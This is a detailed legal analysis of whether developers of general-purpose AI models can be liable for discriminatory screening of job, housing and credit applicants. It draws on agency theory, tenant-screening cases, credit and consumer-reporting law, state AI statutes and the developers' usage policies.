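Influencing an employer's decision does not make a company the employer's agent. Applicants would point out that the developer supplied most of the judgment, since the employer wrote a few lines about customer service and nearly everything else that separates a score of 71 from a score of 64 came from training. But the publishers of Duke Power's aptitude tests chose the questions, and the defendant in *Griggs* was still Duke Power.

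Applicants could also argue that one flaw in a popular model may shut the same people out of jobs at thousands of companies, and that the developer could correct it once for everybody. This is a strong policy reason to involve the developer, but a weaker legal argument. In *Mobley*, the "common component" helped make a disparity plausible but did not help show that Workday was an agent. As Chang notes, the collective in that case also depends on what the software does, not on its code base, which complicates a claim against a developer whose only connection with the applicant may be the code base. Because a new prompt can change the size of a disparity, applicants would also need evidence that the flaw persists across prompts.

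The employer's inability to inspect the model gives only limited support for suing the developer, because the developer often can't explain an individual score either. The developer can retrain the model, which is a reason to require it to run tests or share information, but this doesn't show that it agreed to act for the employer.

Developers can argue that the employer chose the use and wrote the prompt. This defence is weak, because employers also write briefs for recruitment firms, and those firms can still be liable for discrimination. A vague brief delegates more of the decision than a detailed one, so the defence is weaker when the prompt specifies less.

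In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Hannah Chang (2026; not the Chang discussed above) expect developers to borrow a defence from copyright law. In the *Sony* case (1984), the Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for its customers' copying, because the machine had substantial lawful uses. A developer could likewise present its model as a general-purpose tool. But Title VII has no equivalent rule, and a recruitment firm can be liable for discriminating on behalf of one client even if its work for all its other clients is lawful.

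Developers have a better argument about cost. Chang answers the software industry's complaints by noting that staffing agencies have operated under agency liability for decades. But a staffing agency can earn thousands of dollars from one placement and set its prices accordingly. A developer might earn a few dollars from scoring 1,000 résumés, and it can't charge extra for the risk unless it knows that the documents are résumés.

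### Walters v. OpenAI

Developers can also cite a ruling from outside employment law. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary with the false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

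According to Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". It noted that ChatGPT's replies had warned him that it could not open the link he provided and that the complaint was more recent than its training data. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted he had not believed the accusation. According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl had good reason to doubt it because he sat on the foundation's board, and he established within 90 minutes that it was false.

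Chang reads *Walters* as marking the outer limit of agency liability. Riehl chose the prompt, read the answer and judged it for himself, so he had not delegated any decision to OpenAI.

That comparison suits an employer whose recruiter reads every résumé and treats the score as a hint, but the employer in the résumé example never reads the 736 résumés it rejects. Riehl could check a factual mistake against a court file. A low score isn't that kind of mistake, and nothing alerts the recruiter if a good applicant gets 58 instead of 74.

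The legal questions differ too. Defamation depends on what a reader would understand, so a warning to Riehl could defeat a claim by Walters, even though Walters had never agreed to OpenAI's terms. In a disparate impact claim, it doesn't matter what the employer believed about the scores, because an employer that distrusts them but uses them anyway produces the same selection rates.

### Other routes to the developer

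If a court refuses to treat the developer as the employer's agent, a rejected applicant can argue several other theories of liability, which differ in what the applicant must prove about the developer.

| Theory | What the applicant must show | Knowledge or defect required |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | The vendor passed part of the employer's screening to the developer | No knowledge of the disparity |
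| Indirect employer | The developer interfered with access to a job and had unusual control over it | No knowledge of the employer's own conduct |
| Employment agency | The developer regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers | Possibly intent to discriminate |
| Aiding and abetting (California) | The developer gave an employer substantial help to discriminate | Knowledge that the employer was breaking the law |
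| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | A harm that it should have foreseen |
| Product liability | The model's design or warnings made it unreasonably dangerous | A defect, usually including a safer design that was available |

Sub-agency is the most direct way to extend liability from the vendor to the developer. Under the *Restatement*, a sub-agent is someone an agent appoints to do part of the work it has agreed to do for the principal, and the agent needs the principal's authority to make the appointment. An employer that has never heard of the developer may not have authorised its appointment, although a clause allowing the vendor to use subcontractors might be enough. A court would also have to distinguish a sub-agent from a supplier. A vendor that uses the model to extract dates is buying a component, as it does when it rents storage,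 but one that sends the model each résumé and asks how good the applicant is comes much closer to subcontracting the screening.

California is probably the best place to try this theory. Its regulations, as Chang quotes them, define an agent as any person acting for an employer "directly or indirectly" to exercise a traditional employer function. Judge Lin ruled in June 2026 that California law can cover a company's conduct in the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there, so applicants outside California could try to use that ruling.

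The indirect employer theory fits less well. Judge Lin's 2024 order quotes a Ninth Circuit decision that requires discriminatory "interference" by a party with "some peculiar control" over the worker's relationship with the employer. The hospital in *Sibley* controlled the nurse's access to patients, but a developer that only returns a score can't block an applicant's access to the employer, because the employer can ignore the score or switch models. The theory is more plausible if the developer's AI agent sends the rejection before a recruiter sees the application.

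A developer might become an employment agency by entering the recruitment business. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it planned a jobs platform to match workers with employers. Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency failed because he had found the jobs himself, whereas a matching service would find them for him. But even a developer that is an employment agency might avoid a disparate impact claim. Workday argued that Title VII and the disability statute don't allow such claims against employment agencies, and Judge Lin did not need to decide the point.

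### Negligence and product liability

A tort claim does not depend on who counts as an employer. The main difficulty here is that a rejected applicant has lost a chance of a job, which is a financial harm rather than a physical one. Mukherjee and Chang cite the standard legal summaries, under which the general duty of reasonable care applies to conduct that creates a risk of physical harm, and product liability covers "tangible personal property". Courts are usually reluctant to make one stranger pay for another's purely financial loss, whether or not software caused it.

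If a court accepted that a developer owes applicants a duty of care, an applicant could easily show that the harm was foreseeable, because developers write rules about hiring uses. Showing that the developer was careless would be harder. According to Dori, Walters lost on negligence partly because he had no evidence of the procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, while OpenAI had evidence that it led the industry in reducing errors. An applicant would need an expert to testify that competent developers check before release how their models score résumés from different groups, and that this developer did not. This evidence would be easier to find if such checks became normal practice.

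A product liability claim would look more like the disparate impact test. To prove a design defect, the applicant would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as another version of the model that performed as well and produced a smaller gap between groups. This resembles a less discriminatory alternative, except that the design would be judged on all the model's uses. A version that scored résumés for customer-service jobs more fairly might be worse at translation or coding, and the developer would say that no reasonable company would release it. A claim about inadequate warnings has little chance when the developer has told customers not to let the model make hiring decisions alone.

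The requirement of a tangible product may be less of an obstacle than it was. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind the chatbot, and against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component, the underlying model. Google's alleged role is close to that of a developer whose model underlies a vendor's screening tool. But the harm in *Garcia* was a death, so the case does not help an applicant recover for a lost job.

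### What the developers' policies require

All four companies have published rules that apply to employment, credit and housing decisions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed. It lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" as a high-risk use, along with approving or denying loans and rental applications. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it and must have authority to change it. The customer must also tell the applicant that AI was involved.

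The policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's August 2025 *Usage policy update* said the high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. That seems to have excluded an employer's internal ranking.

Anthropic exempts cases in which the model applies a fixed rule and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Judge Lin drew nearly the same line. The exemption would cover the forklift question but not the 0-to-100 score. By regulating the score, Anthropic effectively acknowledges that its model can exercise judgment about applicants, which a plaintiff would want to quote.

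OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and name employment, housing and credit among those areas. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual ChatGPT accounts, are much stricter. They forbid using output about a person for any purpose that could have a "legal or material impact" on them, including employment, credit and housing decisions. A recruiter who uses a personal account to score 1,000 résumés and acts on the scores breaks these terms, even if she reviews every résumé.

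Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* similarly bars automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision", for example in employment, finance or housing. Meta takes a different approach with its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Its *Use Policy* for Llama 3 forbids users to engage in or facilitate "discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct" in providing employment, credit or housing, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the clause.

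Meta has since released a model on looser terms. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer came out in August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the trade body OpenUK, as saying that such models come "without any commercial restrictions". An employer that screens applicants with Muse Glimmer must still obey Title VII, but the licence adds no rule about hiring.

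Human review also does little about disparate impact unless the reviewer looks at the results as a whole. A recruiter could spend five minutes on each of the 1,000 résumés and find every score defensible, and the ratio of selection rates would stay at 0.70. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks customers in its policy to compare selection rates between groups.

These policies show that the developer foresaw the use, which helps a negligence claim, but they also make the developer look less like an agent. A principal normally instructs its agent, and here the developer is telling the employer how to behave and may cut off its access. That argument would be stronger if developers regularly enforced the rules on hiring. Anthropic says it uses detection and monitoring to enforce its policy, but a batch of résumés looks much the same whether or not a recruiter reviews the scores afterwards.

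### What a contract can and cannot do

Developers' business terms place most of the risk on the customer. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they suit its purpose. It provides the services "as is", apart from a promise that they will match their documentation. ConductAtlas records a newer version of the agreement that took effect in January 2026. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 provides the model and its output without warranties.

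Such clauses can determine which of the two companies ends up paying. Suppose the employer in the résumé example spent $400 on OpenAI's service over the past year, and a court orders it to pay rejected applicants $200,000. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises to cover third-party claims about intellectual property, but makes no similar promise about discrimination. If the employer sued OpenAI for breach of contract, the agreement would limit its recovery to the $400 it had paid, unless OpenAI had committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

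The customer's obligations are larger. It must indemnify OpenAI, meaning cover OpenAI's losses and legal fees, when a third party's claim relates to the customer's applications or content, or to use of the services that breaks the agreement. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities. Even if the applicants won the $200,000 from OpenAI, the employer might have to pay all of it.

Courts may not enforce every such promise. After the July 2024 ruling in *Mobley*, the employer-side law firm Fisher Phillips warned that public policy often prevents a company from transferring the cost of its own discrimination to another. The firm was advising employers that hoped to shift the cost to a vendor, but the same objection could defeat a developer that tried to shift its own liability to an employer. The firm also suggests that an employer could sue its vendor for breach of contract or deceptive business practices.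 An employer with no useful clause can't use Title VII to make the other company share the cost, because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that the statute gives employers no right to contribution.

The agreement between the employer and the developer doesn't limit an applicant's claims, because she didn't sign it. She can sue either of them on any theory the law allows. The "as is" clause is no defence to her claim, since disparate impact liability does not depend on what anyone promised about the model.

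A rejected applicant would also find it difficult to rely on the contract. Anthropic's policy says that its high-risk requirements "are meant to protect individuals", and she might argue that this lets her sue an employer that skipped the required human review. But courts usually want clearer evidence that the parties meant to let outsiders enforce their agreement.

OpenAI's terms for individuals could affect an applicant who has her own ChatGPT account. They require users to arbitrate claims relating to its consumer services individually and to give up class actions. If the recruiter had used a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI could argue that the applicant's discrimination claim against it relates to those services and that she had agreed to arbitrate it. A judge might well refuse to read the clause so broadly, because the applicant agreed to it for her own use of ChatGPT, not the recruiter's.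 The argument would be weaker still if the employer had used OpenAI's business service, which those terms do not cover.

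## Do housing, credit and consumer-reporting laws reach further?

A job applicant who sues a developer under Title VII has to show that the developer is an employer, an agent or an employment agency. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 has no similar requirement for rejected tenants. The Act prohibits anyone from refusing to rent or sell a home because of race, national origin or another listed trait, or from acting to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one. Courts have applied that wording to towns, insurers and estate agents as well as landlords. The Supreme Court relied on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable" in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), where it held that the Act covers disparate impact.

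Two lawsuits against tenant-screening companies show how far this wording extends to a supplier that never rents to anyone.

### CoreLogic and the landlord's settings

In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches for criminal records. CrimSAFE reported "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential turned him down. The record was a shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania that had not gone to trial and was later withdrawn. Fourteen months after rejecting him, WinnResidential let him move in. Arroyo sued CoreLogic, arguing that denying people housing over criminal records has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

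After a trial, a district court ruled that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit held that the Act excludes no class of defendant, but it reached the same result on other grounds. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant proximately caused the denial, meaning that its conduct was closely enough connected to the harm, and Arroyo had not. Under a 2017 Supreme Court decision, foreseeability alone isn't enough. Liability generally stops at the first step in the causal chain, and WinnResidential made several decisions between CoreLogic's product and the rejection.

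WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It also decided who could see the full report and whether to reject the applicant. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented discriminatory screening by leaving out old records and charges without convictions. The court answered that federal law allows companies to report such records, and that making a supplier liable for not restricting them would go far beyond the first step.

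She also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which a biased person can be responsible for a decision that someone else makes without independent judgment. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because the screening policies "did not originate with CoreLogic".

The court may have overestimated how much judgment the landlord exercised. WinnResidential had told a state commission that it didn't know the facts behind the criminal findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. The leasing agent, who couldn't see the record, ignored an instruction to verify it and told Arroyo that the application had failed. But CoreLogic gave every new user full access by default, and WinnResidential itself had hidden the details from its on-site staff.

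The court also dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim, since an advocacy group can't sue merely because it has spent money opposing a practice. This is a practical setback for tenants, because such groups can investigate screening software far better than one rejected applicant can.

### SafeRent and a score the landlord could not change

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* concerned the supplier's own formula. A management company in Massachusetts turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, because her SafeRent score was too low. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the company replied that it could not override the result. She and another applicant alleged that the score relied on credit history but ignored vouchers, which usually pay most of the rent, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

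In July 2023, a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed the disparate impact claim against SafeRent to proceed, although the company argued that it did not make housing decisions. The judge based the ruling on allegations that landlords relied on a score whose formula SafeRent controlled. The parties settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would not score voucher holders unless a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs had validated the score.

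| | CoreLogic | SafeRent | Landlord using a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Records that match the landlord's filters | A score from the supplier's formula | Whatever the prompt requests, such as a ranking |
| Source of the criteria | Landlord | SafeRent | Mostly the model's training, if the prompt is short |
| Final decision | Landlord | Landlord, allegedly relying on the score | Landlord, unless the model sends the rejections |
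| How the case ended | CoreLogic won after a trial and an appeal | Settlement after an early ruling for the tenants | No comparable case |

The two results are compatible. The judge in *SafeRent* had to accept the tenants' allegations as true, while the court in *CoreLogic* was reviewing findings of fact made after a trial. Landlords could also change the lookback period in CoreLogic's product, but they couldn't change SafeRent's secret formula. Still, SafeRent's customers made the final decision too, and a court that applied the first-step rule strictly might have ruled for SafeRent at trial.

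### HUD's rule and the developer

The Second Circuit took its three-step test from a 2013 regulation that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal in January 2026. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains that the department would leave the standards entirely to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) also proposed removing disparate impact from its Title VI rules for grant recipients. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

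Repealing HUD's rule would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, so tenants could still sue. But federal appeals courts disagree about how much proof of causation the decision requires. The Fifth Circuit reads it as more demanding than HUD's rule, while the Second Circuit doesn't think it created a new test. Without a national regulation, a tenant's chances could depend more on where she lives. State officials may also bring cases, and the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing and lending.

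Suppose a landlord pastes 200 rental applications into a general-purpose model, asks for the 20 most reliable tenants, and rents only to people on that list. The landlord hasn't chosen which offences count or how far back to look. The model's criteria for "reliable" come mostly from its training, so a rejected tenant could argue, with a stronger claim than Arroyo had, that the policy originated with the developer.

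The developer would argue that the landlord still chose to act on the list, and that failing to block the prompt is no more unlawful than failing to leave out old records. It could also point to a usage policy that requires human review, which might help it in the same way as CoreLogic's instruction to verify the records. The court gave weight to that instruction even though the leasing agent had ignored it. The tenant would have the strongest case if the developer's AI agent sent the rejections, because the landlord would then make no decision between the model's output and the denial.

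### Who is a creditor?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies only to creditors. It defines a creditor as anyone who regularly extends, renews or continues credit, or regularly arranges for others to do so, along with some companies that take over loans. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines the term more broadly, to include anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business.

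A bank is clearly a creditor, but a developer whose model scores the bank's applicants is much harder to classify. The official commentary says that a potential buyer of a loan can be a creditor if it influences the decision by indicating whether it will buy. A developer arguably influences the decision too, but it has no stake in the loan and may not know the loan exists. Even a creditor isn't responsible for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before getting involved. A developer that has never seen the bank's prompt would rely heavily on that exception.

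Regardless of who counts as a creditor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed disparate impact from Regulation B. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) dates the deleted provision, known as the effects test, to 1977. The CFPB published the change in April 2026 after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The CFPB also declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact.

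NFHA and three other plaintiffs sued in May. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination, so the change threatens their business as well as borrowers. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, which Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, finds noteworthy. The rule took effect on July 21, and briefing continues until January 12, 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which might well agree with the CFPB. The Act has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable", and the Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

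A borrower can still ask a judge to read the Act differently from the CFPB. However, the Act protects a lender that follows the regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. A car lender therefore has little reason to fear a federal disparate impact claim at the moment. A mortgage lender faces more risk because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

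State officials have challenged lenders' models. In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. She also alleged that Earnest had a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

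The default rate may help predict whether a borrower will repay, but using it can be unfair because it means judging her partly by what her classmates did. Earnest admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to test its models, put its fair-lending procedures in writing and report to the state.

The attorney general relied partly on the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, so the CFPB's change does not remove the basis for similar cases. But the settlement put the duty to test on Earnest, the lender.

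A lender that used a general-purpose model under similar terms would have to test it in its own lending process, and might ask the developer for versions that don't change so that the test results stayed valid. The lender would also struggle to meet the federal Act's requirement that creditors give rejected applicants specific reasons. A language model can produce a plausible reason, but that reason may not be what determined the score. For now, federal and state credit law give developers an incentive to answer lenders' questions but probably don't make them liable for the answers.

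### Is an AI score a consumer report?

Arroyo also sued CoreLogic under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile reports on people. For that claim, she didn't need to prove that CoreLogic caused the denial of housing. The trial court awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages over the company's handling of her request for Mikhail's file. The Second Circuit reversed the award because she had never sent a valid copy of the document showing that she could act for him.

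Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued an AI hiring vendor under the same Act in a California court in January 2026 (*Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc*). Eightfold allegedly gathers data from social media and other online sources, and its customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). It allegedly rates each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5 and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert".

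The theory depends on two definitions in the Act. A company is a consumer reporting agency if it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports to others. A report is a consumer report if it bears on matters such as someone's character or personal characteristics and the recipient expects to use it to decide whether to hire them. If Eightfold and its scores meet these definitions, employers would have to tell applicants about the report, get their written permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold would have to get employers to certify that they follow these rules, and investigate when an applicant disputes an entry.

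None of this requires a comparison between groups, so the plaintiffs don't need selection rates, an expert on causation or a less discriminatory alternative. A 25-year-old white man has the same claim as Derek Mobley. For a wilful violation, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss. If 50,000 applicants won, the total would be $5 million to $50 million, although in federal court each would still have to show some concrete harm.

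However, an employer could follow every rule and still use a discriminatory score. In the résumé example, the employer could obtain 1,000 signed permissions and send 736 copies of its reports, and the ratio of selection rates would still be 0.70. The right to dispute a report helps an applicant correct factual mistakes, such as a job she never held, but it doesn't help much if the facts are right and the model has scored her 2.3 out of 5. She would at least learn that software had scored her, which she could use in a discrimination claim.

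In the latest reported step in the case, Eightfold replied in April that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). By then the case was in federal court in northern California, under the docket number given in Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

The move helps Eightfold because that court must follow *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). In *Zabriskie*, the Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency when lenders used its software to evaluate borrowers, even though the software had wrongly reported a foreclosure. The court treated the lenders as the evaluators. The plaintiffs' best answer is that Eightfold allegedly adds data it collected itself, so its customers receive more than a tool for analyzing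 their own files.

That distinction would protect most developers. When an employer sends résumés to a general-purpose model with its own prompt, the employer supplies all the information about the applicants, and a developer that runs the model is in much the same position as Fannie Mae. A developer also doesn't set out to supply reports on people, whereas scoring applicants is Eightfold's business. This changes if the model can search the web. A recruiter might ask it to find out what it can about each of 30 finalists and rate their reliability. The developer's system would then be gathering and evaluating information about people, for a fee, for someone who plans to use it in hiring. That is close to what Kistler and Bhaumik describe, although the developer could still deny that this was its purpose.

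### Unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices by almost every kind of business, and a similar federal ban covers consumer finance. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) compares these laws with disparate impact. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

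Suppose a lender's model rejects 100 people who would have repaid their loans, most of them Black, and each loses $400 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, for a total injury of $40,000. The model also reduces defaults, which saves the lender's other customers $90,000 in interest. The rejected applicants could not have avoided the injury, since they didn't know how the model worked, but the benefits outweigh it, so the practice is probably not unfair. A disparate impact claim, where the law still allows one, could succeed on the same facts if the plaintiff found a model that predicted defaults just as well and rejected fewer Black applicants.

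A practice can also be unfair without causing disparate impact. This could easily happen if the 100 people were a random mixture of all groups and nobody else gained anything. Gillis and colleagues therefore argue against the approach of some regulators, who have treated unfairness as if it were the same test as disparate impact. They also point out that nobody has settled what counts as a substantial injury when an algorithm makes the decision, or how to weigh discrimination against business benefits.

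Federal regulators have rarely used their unfairness powers against discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did so in 2022, in a case against Passport, a group of car dealers that had allegedly charged Black and Latino customers more. One commissioner objected that the FTC Act is not an antidiscrimination statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced a similar policy the same year, but a federal court threw out the relevant part of its manual in 2023, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025.

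Unfairness law could still reach a developer more easily than the other statutes, because it does not require the defendant to be an employer or a creditor and has no strict first-step rule. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for letting customers create cheques online without verifying that they owned the accounts. Fraudsters wrote the bad cheques, but the company had made this easy and had received many complaints. A developer that knew its model scored some groups' applications unfairly, and kept promoting it for tenant or employee screening, would be in a similar position. A developer that had never tested the model could more plausibly say that it did not know about the unfair scoring.

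The current FTC is unlikely to bring such a case. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, on the theory that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive people. In December 2025 it set aside the resulting order, citing the administration's AI policy. Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

State versions of the law are more promising. All fifty states have one, and they generally let both individuals and the attorney general sue. However, Gillis and colleagues note that seven states exempt most lenders. A rejected job applicant may also have trouble showing that she is a consumer.

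If a state sued a developer, the outcome would depend largely on how the court defined the practice. If the court defined it as selling a general-purpose model, the developer could point to benefits for millions of people who use the model to write, translate and program, and these would outweigh any plausible number of unfair rejections. But if the practice were promoting the model for screening applicants without first checking how it treats different groups, the only benefit of skipping the check would be the money saved.

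## What do state and city laws require?

States can write rules specifically for automated decisions rather than apply a general ban on unfair practices to them. Colorado, California, Illinois, New Jersey, Texas and Connecticut have all done so since 2024, and New York City did so earlier. These rules add to Title VII and do not depend on the EEOC for enforcement. They differ on who has to act, whether a discriminatory effect is enough for liability without intent, what companies must test or disclose, and who can sue.

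| Law | Who has the duty | Is impact enough without intent? | Testing and disclosure | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Developers and deployers | Depends on existing discrimination law | No testing; developers inform deployers, who inform applicants | Attorney general; applicants only under existing law |
| California employment regulations (October 2025) | Employers and their agents | Yes | Testing is optional but counts as evidence; four years of records | Applicants and the state |
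| Illinois HB 3773 (January 2026) | Employers | Yes | Notice that the employer uses AI | Applicants, after a charge to the state agency |
| New Jersey rules (December 2025) | Employers, landlords, lenders and others | Yes | "Reasonable steps" to check outside tools | Applicants and the state |
| Texas HB 149 (January 2026) | Developers and deployers | No | None for private employers | Attorney general |
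| Connecticut SB 5 (October 2026, with notices from October 2027) | Employers; developers that sell for employment decisions | Depends on existing discrimination law | Notice to applicants; testing counts as evidence | Attorney general for notices; applicants for discrimination |
| New York City Local Law 144 (July 2023) | Employers and employment agencies | Does not ban disparities | Yearly independent audit, with published results | The city |

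### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205 of 2024, was the most ambitious of these. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a decision about a job, a loan, a home or a similar matter. Deployers would have had to assess their systems every year. Developers would have had to document how they had evaluated a system for discrimination, and to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had probably caused discrimination.

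The 2024 Act exempted chatbots whose usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content, unless the chatbot became a substantial factor in hiring or another covered decision. If a recruiter used a chatbot to rank applicants, the chatbot's developer could therefore have owed those applicants a duty of care, even without knowing of the recruiter. The developer would have had difficulty arguing that this use was unforeseeable, because large developers' policies mention hiring.

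The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, the AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce it over the summer. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

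### What Colorado will require instead

The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care. It covers technology that processes personal data and whose output "materially influences" a decision about employment, housing, lending or another listed matter. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The résumé example clearly qualifies. The Act does not cover a recruiter who only asks a model to summarise résumés for her to read, as long as the summary contains no score or recommendation that sways the decision.

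If the employer in the résumé example were in Colorado, it would have to post a notice that it uses such technology. It would also have 30 days to tell each of the 736 rejected applicants what part the model played. An applicant could then ask for the model's name, version and developer, and for the kinds of personal data that went into the decision. She could correct factual mistakes, though not the score itself, and ask for a person to reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable". These rules would help applicants who would otherwise never learn that a model had ranked them. But the employer would not have to disclose selection rates, so an applicant would still need a lawsuit to find out whether her group did worse.

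The developer must describe the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations. It must also give instructions for monitoring and human review, and notify deployers of any update likely to change the output materially, including new model parameters. This notice would help an employer whose validation study no longer applies because the developer has switched models.

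But nobody has to test for disparate impact. The developer has to disclose only the risks it knows about, and a developer that has never compared scores between groups may not know of any. The 2024 Act would have required the developer to explain how it evaluated the system for discrimination.

Only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties, and until 2030 he must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

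### The exemption for chatbots

The new Act exempts technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content. The exemption applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for consequential decisions, and it has an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its output in them.

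The legislature evidently had products such as ChatGPT in mind, but developers' terms differ in how well they meet the second condition. OpenAI's terms for individual accounts probably meet it, because they ban such uses outright. The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably don't, because they allow these uses with human review. Meta's terms for its open models don't meet it either. An employer that sends résumés through a developer's business service may not qualify regardless of the terms, because the model is then communicating with a company, not with consumers.

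The first condition refers to what "a person" intended, not the developer. Under a literal reading, a recruiter who uses an exempt chatbot to rank applicants ends its exemption. That is sensible for her employer, which shouldn't be able to avoid the notice requirements by choosing a chatbot over a hiring tool. The same result would be harsh on the developer if the exemption were its only protection.

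The developer has other protections, however. It owes disclosures only for uses that someone marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the system for. It is liable for discrimination under the Act's liability section only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer itself intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. And a company does not count as a developer if another firm built the company's model into a tool without the company's "actual knowledge".

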